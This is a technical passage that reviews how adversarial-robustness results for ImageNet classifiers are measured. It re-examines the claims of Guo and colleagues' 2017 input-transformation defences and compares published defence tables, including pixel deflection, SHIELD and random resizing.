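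The check can't settle how large the perturbations are in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, where Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) give their attacks a budget of 0.02 to 0.04 in "normalized RMSE". If they divided by the size of the image, 0.04 is about 4/255, and if they did not, it is about 10/255. They compare their budget directly with the 0.06 of Guo and colleagues, which suggests the smaller value.

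### Counting correct answers

In an invented example, an undefended network labels 760 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack fools it on 700 of those 760, leaving 60 correct. The experimenter then applies a transformation to all the attacked images before classification, which restores the correct label on 560 of the 700. For simplicity, the example assumes that the transformation changes no other predictions, so the 60 stay right, the 240 that were wrong from the start stay wrong, and clean images keep their predicted labels.

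| Measure | What it divides | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy on all images | correct labels by 1,000 | 6.0% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy on images first classified correctly | correct labels by 760 | 7.9% | 81.6% |
| Attack success rate | newly wrong labels by 760 | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| Destruction rate | restored labels by 700 | none | 80.0% |

The same experiment can thus appear in a paper as 62%, 80% or almost 82%.

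Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the network ranks the true class first. Some ImageNet work also reports top-5 accuracy, which only requires the true class to be among the five most probable. Prakash and colleagues reject top-5 accuracy as a test of defences because the true class often stays in the top five after an attack. In their experiments, the wrong label predicted after an attack was the network's second-ranked class for the clean image in nearly 40% of cases.

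They also leave out every image that the network mislabels before the attack, because an attacker could return such an image unchanged and claim a success. Their ResNet-50 labelled 76% of 1,000 random validation images correctly, but they report its accuracy without attack or defence as 100%. Dividing a top-1 accuracy by the clean accuracy converts it to their scale (62.0 / 0.76 = 81.6 in the example), provided that the network does not later correctly label any image it first mislabelled.

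Attack success rate has several definitions. Dong and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the number of images that the tested system labels correctly before the attack. This can favour a defence that lowers accuracy on clean images. For example, a system that labels 300 of the 1,000 clean images correctly, and still labels 270 of them correctly under attack, has an attack success rate of 10% and an accuracy under attack of 27%. The system in the table has a higher attack success rate, 18.4%, but its accuracy under attack is 62%. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask for the clean accuracy alongside every result.

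Guo and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all predictions that the attack changes, including changes from one wrong label to another. If the attack on the undefended network in the example also changed 200 of the 240 wrong labels, the success rate by this definition would be 90.0% instead of 92.1%. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only images that receive the chosen label. If 500 of the 1,000 images received it and 440 received some other wrong label, the success rate would be 50%, even though accuracy had fallen to 6%.

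Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate for their printed photographs, and the shares of restored labels in the previous section are destruction rates. Prakash and colleagues used it to compare defences whose inventors had tested them at different perturbation sizes and in different norms. The rate doesn't count correct labels that the defence spoils, and it depends on how many images the attack fooled. Suppose a weak attack fools only 10 of the 760 correctly labelled images, and the defence restores 2 and spoils none. The destruction rate is 20%, which looks poor, but the system still labels 752 of the 1,000 images correctly.

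A randomised defence needs an extra rule for counting accuracy, because the same image may get the right label in one run and a wrong one in the next. Prakash and colleagues took the majority label over ten runs, which raised their defence's accuracy against DeepFool from 86.3% to 90.3%. For some randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled the image in all ten runs. An image that the network mislabels 90% of the time would be mislabelled in all ten only about 35% of the time, so this rule favours the defence.

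The number of images limits how small a difference between two defences any of these measures can detect. With 1,000 random images and an accuracy near 60%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about ±3 percentage points. With all 50,000 validation images, the margin is below half a point.

### Accuracy as a curve

A robustness curve shows accuracy at every budget, starting with clean accuracy at a budget of zero. For a minimum-norm attack, let *d*(*x*) be the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found for image *x*, or zero if the network mislabels the clean image. Accuracy at budget *ε* is the share of images with *d*(*x*) > *ε*. Dong and colleagues draw the same curve for fixed-budget attacks by searching for the smallest *ε* at which the attack succeeds on each image.

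This shortcut works only if the attack runs against the system under test. In a gray-box benchmark, *d*(*x*) is the distance at which the undefended network fails, and the defended system may fail at a much larger distance or not at all. The experimenter therefore has to make new images at each perturbation size and run them through the defence, as Guo and colleagues did.

Some papers report the success rate at one budget, and others report the median size of a successful perturbation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls these two criteria incompatible. A curve of accuracy against budget shows both. Its height at 4/255 is the accuracy at that budget, and the median perturbation size for images classified correctly before the attack is the budget at which accuracy has fallen to half its starting value.

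Two networks can rank differently at different perturbation sizes. Scionis and colleagues tested ten robust ImageNet networks and found one pair whose order reverses beyond the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255. At that budget, one network has an accuracy of 54.1% and the other 45.3%, but the second is ahead at larger budgets. The researchers also measured the area under each network's curve of accuracy against perturbation size, as a percentage of the area under a combined curve that uses the most robust network for each image. By this measure the two are almost level, at 75.0% and 74.1%. The lead of nearly nine points at 4/255 is therefore a poor guide to which network is more robust overall, though it is still the right figure for someone who cares only about perturbations of that size.

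This was the only such crossing they observed beyond 4/255 under L-infinity. But over the whole range of budgets, all ten networks moved by at least two ranks. Dong and colleagues had found in 2019 that the order of defences could change with the budget or the number of attack steps.

The norm can matter as much as the budget. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, two networks in the same pool have similar accuracy, 45.3% and 46.1%. At an L2 budget of 3.0, the first network's accuracy is only 4.8%, while the second's is 25.6%.

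Curves also help identify attacks that don't work properly. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on 1,000 equally frequent classes can't be above 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. If accuracy levels off before that, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist. In the gray-box test of Guo and colleagues, the accuracy of quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew, as one would expect if the attack was changing images in a direction that affected the bare network but not the defended one.

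Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They consider a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after 10. Athalye and colleagues disagree, arguing that if two defences fail at the same perturbation budget, a longer computation doesn't make either more robust. Their view is sounder for claims about robustness within a budget, since an attacker can wait. The curve remains useful for checking that the attack has finished, because if accuracy is still falling at the last step, more steps would lower it further.

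### The worst result for each image

Most benchmarks run several attacks and report an accuracy for each. The lowest of these can greatly overstate the network's robust accuracy, because different attacks may fool it on different images. Suppose a network labels all of 1,000 images correctly before any attack. One attack fools it on 400 images and another fools it on a different 400, so its accuracy is 60% under each. Only 200 images withstand both attacks, so its accuracy is 20% against an attacker who can use either. If both attacks had fooled it on the same 400 images, the joint accuracy would have been 60%. The separate accuracies are the same in both cases, so the joint accuracy can't be calculated from them.

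Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging. If *r*(*a*, *x*) is 1 when the network labels image *x* correctly after attack *a* and 0 when it does not, the two summaries are:

- lowest average: min over *a* of [mean over *x* of *r*(*a*, *x*)], which is 60% in the example;
- average of the worst: mean over *x* of [min over *a* of *r*(*a*, *x*)], which is 20%.

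If an image counts as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack, the resulting accuracy can never be higher than the lowest accuracy under any single attack. It is the better estimate of robustness because an image is robust only if no perturbation within the budget changes its predicted label, and one successful attack is enough to disprove that. It is still only an upper bound, since an untried attack might fool more images.

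The average of the worst understates accuracy against an attacker who gets a single attempt and can't observe the result, because such an attacker doesn't know which attack will work on which image. The lowest average describes that situation better, but it measures the success of one fixed strategy, not whether adversarial examples exist within the budget.

Separate accuracies are often compatible with a wide range of joint accuracies. For cropping in the gray-box test with a retrained network, Guo and colleagues report between 41% and 50% for each of the four attacks, so the joint accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41%. A further attack lowers the joint accuracy only if it fools the network on images that the other attacks don't. Carlini and colleagues note that running both iterative FGSM and PGD adds little because the two are so similar.

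Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, with their own set of minimum-norm attacks on current networks. At an L2 budget of 3.0, AutoAttack left one ImageNet network with 20.3% accuracy, while the worst results from their own set left 15.5%. Under L-infinity the gap was much smaller, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average over the 13 networks held out for testing.

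## What did the 2017 comparison of input transformations find?

Guo and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and Cornell University posted their comparison in October 2017 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. Many defences at the time changed the network's training. Guo and colleagues wanted to transform the input image instead, because a transformation can be applied before any network. Earlier attempts with JPEG compression and rescaling had not been very effective. A better transformation would have to remove the adversarial perturbation, preserve enough of the image for the network to recognise it, and still work when the attacker knows something about the defence.

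"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" reported that its best defence eliminated 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. The paper's tables support both figures under a particular reading of "eliminated", but none of the experiments included an attacker who accounted for the transformation.

### The five transformations

Cropping takes 30 random 90×90-pixel squares from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Each square contains about 16% of the picture, and enlarging it stretches the perturbation by a factor of 2.5. An attack computes the change to each pixel for one position and scale, so the perturbation may lose its effect when cropping alters both.

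Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to 3 bits, leaving eight levels instead of 256. This removes a small perturbation from most pixel values but enlarges it in the others, so the average change is as large as before. If the eight levels are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 36 of the original levels apart. A change of six levels then disappears in roughly five pixel values out of six. In the rest, it crosses a rounding threshold and becomes a change of about 36.

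JPEG compression represents each small block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, with the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. Guo and colleagues used quality 75 out of 100, a fairly mild setting.

Total variance minimisation drops about half of the pixel values at random and then looks for a simple image that fits the rest. For an image *x*, Guo and colleagues compute the reconstruction *z* that minimises

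‖(1 − *X*) ⊙ (*z* − *x*)‖₂ + *λ* · TV(*z*)

*X* is a random array of zeros and ones that selects which pixel values to keep, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. (The kept values are those where *X* is 1 in the paper's text, but those where *X* is 0 in its printed formula. This makes no difference at a dropout probability of one half.) The total variation TV(*z*) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns, so fine speckle increases it across the whole image, while an edge between two objects increases it only along that edge. *λ*, set to 0.03, controls how far *z* may depart from the kept pixel values to become smoother.

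In Guo and colleagues' example, the procedure removes almost all of the perturbation from the smooth background but also alters detailed parts of the picture. They expected it to work because adversarial perturbations tend to be small and localised, but FGSM's perturbation, though small, covers the whole image.

Image quilting replaces each 5-by-5-pixel patch of the image with the most similar patch from a database of one million clean ones. Neighbouring patches overlap, and the algorithm cuts each overlap along the line where the seam shows least. The database patches come from ImageNet's training images, and the code that Guo and colleagues released takes 50 from each of 20,000 images. None of the original pixels remain in the result, but they still influence which patches the algorithm selects.

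In the first two experiments, quilting used the nearest patch, so the same image gave the same result every time. In the later experiments, it picked at random from the ten nearest patches.

### How strong the attacks were

All the attacks were untargeted. For most experiments the source network was an ordinary ResNet-50.

Neither the printed formula for iterative FGSM nor the released code clips the image to a perturbation budget during the ten steps. The average normalised L2-dissimilarity therefore doesn't determine how much a single pixel value can change. For example, an image with an RMS pixel value of 0.4 and a normalised dissimilarity of 0.06 has an RMS distortion of 0.024. If each pixel value kept moving in one direction for all ten steps, each step would be 0.0024 and no value would change by more than about 6/255. If the directions were random at each step, the step size would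 have to be about 0.0076, and a value that moved in the same direction every time would change by about 19/255.

DeepFool could run for up to five rounds, but the released code stops the attack as soon as the label changes. A perturbation of 0.06 is more than 20 times as large as DeepFool needed in its inventors' tests. If ResNet-50 is about as easy to fool as the networks in those tests, the first lengthened step would take most images across the decision boundary and end the attack. At this size, DeepFool may therefore have been close to a one-step attack, with a gradient computed only at the original image.

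The experimenters ran Carlini-Wagner for 100 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.001, *κ* set to 0 and the constant *c* fixed at 10, then scaled up the resulting perturbation. The released version of the attack has options for random cropping, dropping pixels and penalising total variation, which an attacker could use to prepare for some of the defences. The paper describes the attack without these options.

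With these settings, attacks on ResNet-50 without an input transformation nearly always succeeded, except for FGSM, which succeeded 80–90% of the time.

### An ordinary network behind a transformation

In the first experiment, Guo and colleagues applied each transformation to the adversarial images, then classified the results with the same ResNet-50 that the attacker had used. The network labels 76% of clean images correctly, so no defence could be expected to do better.

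Without input transformations, the attacks almost always succeeded. With cropping, the network labelled 40–60% of the attacked images correctly, depending on the attack and the perturbation size. With total variance minimisation or quilting, it labelled 30–40% correctly.

The figures for quilting are hard to interpret because quilting also greatly reduced this network's accuracy on clean images. The network had been trained on cropped images but not on quilted ones.

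### Retrained networks that the attacker does not have

To remove this handicap, Guo and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 for each transformation, using images transformed that way. Quilting and similar transformations were too slow to run during training, so the team computed those images beforehand. They then tested the new networks on the adversarial images from the first experiment. This was a black-box experiment because the attacker had computed the adversarial images against the ordinary ResNet-50, without the new networks' weights.

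Accuracy rose sharply with all the transformations. Guo and colleagues write that quilting defended against 80–90% of attacks of all four types, even when the normalised dissimilarity approached 0.08.

They then combined transformations and tried other network designs. To combine quilting with total variance minimisation, they gave the quilted image half the weight in the prediction and split the other half among ten reconstructions, each with different pixels dropped. To add cropping, they averaged over ten random crops of the transformed images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for perturbations of average size 0.06, all computed against the ordinary ResNet-50.

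| Defence | Network tested | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | ResNet-50 | 70.07 | 65.45 | 65.59 | 65.20 | 64.11 |
| Quilting | ResNet-101 | 72.56 | 68.50 | 68.72 | 68.73 | 67.72 |
| Quilting | DenseNet-169 | 70.18 | 65.96 | 66.16 | 65.86 | 65.00 |
| Quilting | Inception-v4 | 73.01 | 67.53 | 69.29 | 68.70 | 68.14 |
| Total variance minimisation and quilting | ResNet-50 | 72.38 | 65.70 | 65.84 | 65.80 | 63.99 |
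| Total variance minimisation and quilting | ResNet-101 | 74.74 | 68.77 | 69.10 | 69.34 | 68.20 |
| Total variance minimisation and quilting | DenseNet-169 | 73.10 | 67.09 | 67.32 | 67.40 | 66.08 |
| Total variance minimisation and quilting | Inception-v4 | 75.55 | 69.19 | 71.05 | 71.03 | 70.13 |
| Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting | ResNet-50 | 72.14 | 66.65 | 67.03 | 67.11 | 65.31 |
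| Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting | ResNet-101 | 74.53 | 69.75 | 70.14 | 70.49 | 69.14 |
| Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting | DenseNet-169 | 72.92 | 67.86 | 68.20 | 68.62 | 66.96 |
| Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting | Inception-v4 | 75.10 | 70.37 | 71.52 | 71.47 | 70.50 |

The best system, Inception-v4 with all three transformations applied to its input, is about 71% accurate under each attack and 75.10% accurate without an attack. FGSM reduces its accuracy the most, by 4.7 percentage points.

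Guo and colleagues attribute gains of 1–2% to combining defences and 2–3% to changing the network design. Much of this improvement reflects higher accuracy on clean images. For ResNet-50, adding the other two transformations to quilting raised accuracy by 2.1 points on clean images and by 1.2 to 1.9 points under attack, so each attack lowered the combined system's accuracy slightly more than it lowered that of quilting alone.

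With all three transformations, Inception-v4 is 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 under attack and 3.0 points more accurate without an attack. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Inception-v4's higher accuracy on clean images may partly explain why it did best.

For each system in the table, the results under the four attacks differ by at most two points. One signed step did about as much damage as a 100-step optimisation, which suggests that the choice of attack mattered little once the images had to work on a different network. The table has no row for a second network without a transformation, so it can't separate the effect of the transformations from the difficulty of transferring an attack.

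### Retrained networks that the attacker has

In the next experiment, the attacker had access to the retrained networks and computed new adversarial images against them, still without including the transformation applied to the images at test time. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were now weak defences. With cropping, total variance minimisation or quilting, the networks labelled up to about 50% of the images correctly.

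At a perturbation size of 0.06, ResNet-50 with quilting was 64–66% accurate in the black-box setting, where the attacker lacked its weights, and 31–40% accurate when the attacker had them. The attacker did not use quilting in either case, and accuracy without an attack was about 70% in both. Knowing the weights therefore let the attacker lower accuracy by a further 26–34 points, depending on the attack, whereas the black-box transfer attacks had lowered it by only about five.

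Retraining raised accuracy with quilting from 30–40% to around 65%, but almost all of this gain disappeared once the attacker had the new weights. The low scores before retraining and after this stronger attack have partly different causes. Quilting confused the ordinary network even on clean images, while the retrained network handled quilted images well and lost accuracy because of the attack.

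### The comparison with ensemble adversarial training

Guo and colleagues then compared their defences with ensemble adversarial training, which they regarded as the state of the art. Tramèr and colleagues had introduced it earlier in 2017. Ordinary adversarial training uses examples made against the network as it learns. The ensemble version adds examples made against other, already trained networks, so the network is trained on a greater variety of perturbations.

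Guo and colleagues used a network that Tramèr and colleagues had released. In the text, Guo and colleagues describe it as an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on FGSM examples computed against Inception-ResNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but in the caption of their results table they call it an Inception-v4. The other three defences in the table use ResNet-50 networks retrained on transformed images. The researchers attacked each network separately, with an average perturbation size of 0.06, and reported top-1 accuracy in per cent.

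| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

Ensemble adversarial training did best against FGSM, the attack used in its training. Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting each outperformed it against the other attacks, and combining the three gave 51.51% accuracy under DeepFool.

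The rows cover different kinds of attack, however. The network of Tramèr and colleagues has no transformation in front of it, so the attacker computed gradients for the exact system under test, which makes its scores white-box results by the definition used here. The other rows are gray-box results, because the attacker computed gradients for the retrained ResNet-50 alone and the experimenters then put a transformation in front of it.

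Guo and colleagues acknowledge two "small differences" in assumptions between their defences and ensemble adversarial training. The first favours their defences, because the attacker doesn't know part of how they work. The second favours ensemble adversarial training, which uses knowledge of the attacks while their defences do not. The second difference shows in the table's FGSM column, where the adversarially trained network is far ahead. The table can't show how much the first matters, because in no row did the attacker take the transformation into account.

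That first difference is hard to call small. When the experimenters withheld the retrained weights from the attacker, accuracy with quilting was 26 to 34 points higher, so what the attacker doesn't know can matter a great deal. A fairer test would have computed the attacks through the transformations, or put a hidden transformation in front of the adversarially trained network as well. Guo and colleagues planned to study such combinations in later work.

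The transformations' scores are also a sign that the attacks were not optimised against the whole system. Total variance minimisation left 31.37% accuracy against FGSM, 40.99% against iterative FGSM and 48.41% against Carlini-Wagner. Iterative attacks usually do more damage than a single step on an unprotected network, but here they did less, which should not happen when an attacker optimises against the whole system. This resembles the photographs of Kurakin and colleagues, in which perturbations from iterative attacks survived printing less often than those from FGSM.

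Guo and colleagues conclude that their defences are 18–24 times more robust than ensemble adversarial training against DeepFool. They obtained these factors by dividing the accuracies of their three defences, 34.54% to 44.92%, by the adversarially trained network's accuracy of 1.84%. Because the divisor is so small, slight changes in it change the factors greatly. If that network's accuracy had been 0.5%, the factors would have been 69 to 90, although the transformations would have protected no more images. The same calculation gives factors of about 7 to 9 for iterative FGSM and 1.4 to 2.2 for Carlini-Wagner. Even for DeepFool, the difference is less dramatic when measured by error rates, since the adversarially trained network mislabelled 98% of the images and the network with cropping mislabelled 55%.

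### What "60%" and "90%" refer to

In their abstract, Guo and colleagues claim that their best defence eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. The highest gray-box accuracy in the results above for retrained networks is 51.51%, and the highest black-box accuracy is 71.52%, so the abstract's percentages are not accuracies.

They do not define "eliminates", but the numbers fit if we divide accuracy under attack by the 76% that an ordinary ResNet-50 achieves on clean images. By this measure, the best single transformation against each attack scores 58–65% in the gray-box test, and the combination of three reaches 68% against DeepFool. The best system in the black-box test scores 93–94%. Quilting with ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 64–66%, which becomes 84–86% after the same division and agrees with the statement that quilting defends against 80–90% of attacks.

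On this reading, the 60% figure holds if the transformation is chosen to suit the attack. Cropping works best against FGSM, iterative FGSM and DeepFool, and total variance minimisation against Carlini-Wagner. No single transformation reaches 60% against all four. Cropping falls to 54% against Carlini-Wagner, total variance minimisation to 41% against FGSM, and quilting to 40% against Carlini-Wagner. A defender has to choose before seeing the attack, so each defence's lowest score across the four attacks would have been a more cautious summary.

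The paper's introduction also gives the average perturbation as 8%, but both tables use 6%. The 8% figure may come from the accuracy curves, which extend to about that level.

### The argument from randomness and non-differentiability

Guo and colleagues argue that their defences should also hold up against attackers who know more than the ones they tested. All four attacks need a gradient, so an attacker who wants to account for the transformation has to compute the gradient through it. This is possible for a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so they expect the filter to be a weak defence. It is harder for total variance minimisation, because the output is the solution of an optimisation problem that changes with each random choice of pixels. Quilting selects patches from a list, and a small change to the image either leaves the selection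 unchanged or switches it abruptly, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Cutting the seams makes a smooth approximation even harder to find.

Guo and colleagues also considered randomness "particularly crucial", and they expected total variance minimisation and quilting to be stronger than fixed procedures such as JPEG compression. If the transformation differs each time, the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for the whole range of possible outcomes, which is harder than fooling the network on one fixed image.

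Guo and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle. A defence that relies on assumptions about the attacker, such as which norm the attack minimises or how many steps it takes, violates the principle because the attacker can change the attack. They make this objection to defences that alter the network, and add that an adversarially trained network is differentiable and therefore open to all the standard attacks. In their view, a transformation makes no such assumptions and so protects against many kinds of attack.

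The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. The attacker leaves out the transformation in every experiment, so it makes no difference whether a gradient could have been computed through it. A median filter would have had the same protection. The scores also depend on the assumption that the attack does not include the transformation, which is the sort of assumption Kerckhoffs's principle rules out. The defender can legitimately keep the random draws secret, but not the use of quilting.

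The evidence that randomness helps is also indirect. The three random defences (cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting) did better in the gray-box test than the two deterministic ones (bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression). But the random defences also change the image far more. A crop omits 84% of it, total variance minimisation drops half of the pixel values, and quilting replaces all of them. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are also non-differentiable, because they round values, so non-differentiability alone evidently did not make a defence strong.

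Guo and colleagues could have tested the effect of randomness directly by comparing quilting that always uses the nearest patch with quilting that picks one of ten patches at random, but they do not report the two versions side by side in the same gray-box experiment. In the black-box experiments, the fixed version stopped 80–90% of attacks by their measure and the random version about 85%, so randomness made little visible difference there. Averaging further weakens the case for randomness, because the average prediction over 30 crops or ten reconstructions varies much less than a single prediction, and an attacker needs only to shift that average.

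Guo and colleagues did not try a white-box attack by the definition used here, although Athalye and colleagues describe them as having tried and failed. The final version of Guo and colleagues' paper once calls the test with retrained weights "white-box", and the released code uses the same label, but the program generates the adversarial images without the transformation. They left attacks designed specifically against their transformations to future work.

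Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 2017 measurements with an Inception v3 network at a smaller perturbation size, 0.01, where the strongest transformations kept more than 60% top-1 accuracy. Within months of the original paper, an attack that accounted for the transformations had reduced that accuracy to 0%.

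## Can results from different defence papers be put in one table?

Between November 2017 and March 2018, five more groups published defences for ImageNet and tested them much as Guo and colleagues had. Another pair of researchers did the same in 2021. Some of these papers reprint or rerun earlier results, but it is hard to rank the defences by the published numbers because the attackers, perturbation sizes and formulas used to produce them often differ, sometimes within a single table.

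### Six defences and what their inventors claimed

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarge each 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of at most 330, then place it at random within a border of zeros that brings it to 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image, and the network needs no retraining. Their attacker had the network but did not know about the resizing. On 5,000 images that all their networks had labelled correctly before the attack, Inception-v3 kept 98.3% accuracy under DeepFool, 96.9% under Carlini-Wagner and 52–65% under FGSM, depending on how large a perturbation FGSM was allowed. They also added the random layers to a network with ensemble adversarial training and entered it in a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. It came second among 107 defences, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences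 Competition* (2018) also records.

The winners were Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), with *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. A denoiser is a second network that cleans the image before classification, and it usually learns to match the clean image pixel by pixel. A denoiser trained this way cut the average pixel error by more than 60% at a budget of 16/255, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8% because the classifier amplified the remaining error from layer to layer. Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser to make the classifier's logits match those for the clean image. Accuracy rose to 69.2% at 16/255 and 75.2% at 4/255, compared with 76.2% on clean images. The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, so the denoiser evidently works in part by adding a helpful perturbation. Liao and colleagues tested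 it only against FGSM and iterative FGSM, which they had also used to make the training images.

Pixel deflection, the method of Prakash and colleagues, deliberately adds noise by replacing 100 randomly chosen pixels per image, each with another pixel from a small window around it. Most of the changes fall outside the main object, because classifiers depend less on the background while attacks alter the whole picture. To locate the object, the method combines heat maps for the network's five highest-ranked classes, since the top class may be a result of the attack. A wavelet filter, which weakens faint detail at several scales, then removes some of the added noise and the attack's perturbation. With a majority vote over ten runs, ResNet-50 classified 98.0% of images correctly under Carlini-Wagner, 90.3% under DeepFool, 83.7% under iterative FGSM and 81.5% under FGSM, counting only images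 it had labelled correctly before the attack.

The other three defences build on JPEG compression, which works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. In *Shield* (2018), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues compress each block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four copies of ResNet-50, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) also lists central cropping among the steps. Das and colleagues claim that their approaches eliminate up to 98% of gray-box attacks and 94% of black-box attacks, but only the 94% is for the full SHIELD system, while the 98% is for plain JPEG at quality 100, the mildest setting.

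Both percentages are the share of the accuracy lost to DeepFool that the defence restored. DeepFool lowered the unprotected network's accuracy from 75.59% to 9.78%. JPEG raised it to 74.41%, restoring (74.41 − 9.78) / (75.59 − 9.78) = 98% of the loss. SHIELD raised it to 71.88%, restoring 94%.

*Feature Distillation* (2018) changes the rounding inside JPEG. Ordinary JPEG rounds fine detail most coarsely because people hardly notice it, but a network may use it to recognise an object. Feature distillation uses small rounding steps for the frequencies the network depends on and larger steps for the rest. The paper claims more than 90% accuracy on adversarial images, with a loss of at most 1% on clean ones.

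Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, also redesign the rounding, and they skip JPEG's colour conversion, which they found reduces accuracy. They fine-tune copies of the network on compressed images with random noise added, as a substitute for adversarial training that takes less computation. The original network and four of these copies choose the label together. They label 66.5% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the original network's 65.4% on its own.

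### The comparison table of Prakash and colleagues

Prakash and colleagues converted other papers' results into destruction rates, the share of successful attacks that a defence undoes, and listed them beside their own. The table below gives the values they published and, under each, the value recalculated from the accuracies in the original papers. The recalculated values do not appear in any of the papers.

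| Defence | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting, printed | 0.611 | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| Accuracy divided by 76% | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| Total variance minimisation and quilting, printed | 0.619 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.841 |
| Accuracy divided by 76% | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.842 |
| Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting, printed | 0.629 | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.859 |
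| Accuracy divided by 76% | 0.877 | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.859 |
| Random resizing and padding, printed | 0.478 | not given | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Destruction rate | 0.478 | not given | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Pixel deflection, printed | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.981 |
| Destruction rate | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.868 | 0.979 |

For the three defences of Guo and colleagues, the values printed in three columns are ResNet-50's black-box accuracies divided by 76%, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images. In the last column, for example, 65.31 / 76 is 0.859. This ratio is not quite a destruction rate, because it credits the defence with images that the attack never fooled and counts errors on clean images against the defence. The combined defence is only 72.14% accurate without any attack, so its score could hardly exceed 0.95.

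The FGSM column doesn't fit this formula. For the combined defence, 66.65 / 76 is 0.877, but the printed value is 0.629, and the column's other two values are also about 0.25 too low. Calculating a true destruction rate instead would not explain the gap. If FGSM had left a fifth of the correctly labelled images unharmed, that rate would be (0.877 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.85.

The table's values for random resizing and padding are true destruction rates, calculated as (defended accuracy − undefended accuracy) / (100 − undefended accuracy). They come from the Inception-v3 results of Xie and colleagues, with FGSM at its smallest budget, 2/255. At 10/255, the FGSM value would have been 0.29 instead of 0.478. The values for padding alone match an experiment in which the attacker had already optimised against three of the four possible image positions, although the caption limits the table to attackers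 who are unaware of the defence.

The same formula reproduces the values for pixel deflection under FGSM and, nearly, under Carlini-Wagner. For iterative FGSM and DeepFool it gives 0.810 and 0.868, but the table has 0.927 and 0.948. The table's rates for these two attacks could be right only if pixel deflection, which causes errors on about 1% of clean images, had also caused errors on about 70% of the images still classified correctly after iterative FGSM and over 20% of those still classified correctly after DeepFool.

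In the printed table, pixel deflection beats all three defences of Guo and colleagues under every attack. After recalculation, the combined defence beats pixel deflection under every attack except Carlini-Wagner. This doesn't make the combined defence better, because the attackers had different information. Prakash and colleagues gave their attacker the weights of the network under test. Guo and colleagues had retrained their networks, but in these results the attacker had access only to the ordinary network.

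Guo and colleagues had also published gray-box results, in which the attacker had the retrained weights. Divided by 76%, the quilting results are 0.52, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.40, far below those for pixel deflection. How the two methods rank therefore depends on which of Guo and colleagues' experiments one copies into the table. The gray-box results are the closer match, though not an exact one because of the retraining.

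Perturbation sizes also differ. Guo and colleagues aimed for an average of 0.06 with all four attacks. Prakash and colleagues report 0.05 for FGSM, 0.03 for iterative FGSM, 0.02 for DeepFool and 0.04 for Carlini-Wagner. Xie and colleagues did not scale DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner to a common size.

The defences also differ in how many predictions they make per image. Pixel deflection takes a vote over ten runs, and the combined defence averages over several reconstructions and crops. Xie and colleagues' defence classified each image once, and they averaged the accuracy of three such runs. Prakash and colleagues write that Xie and colleagues average over 21 crops, but 21 is the number of patterns an attacker used in a separate experiment.

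### Different names for the same attacker

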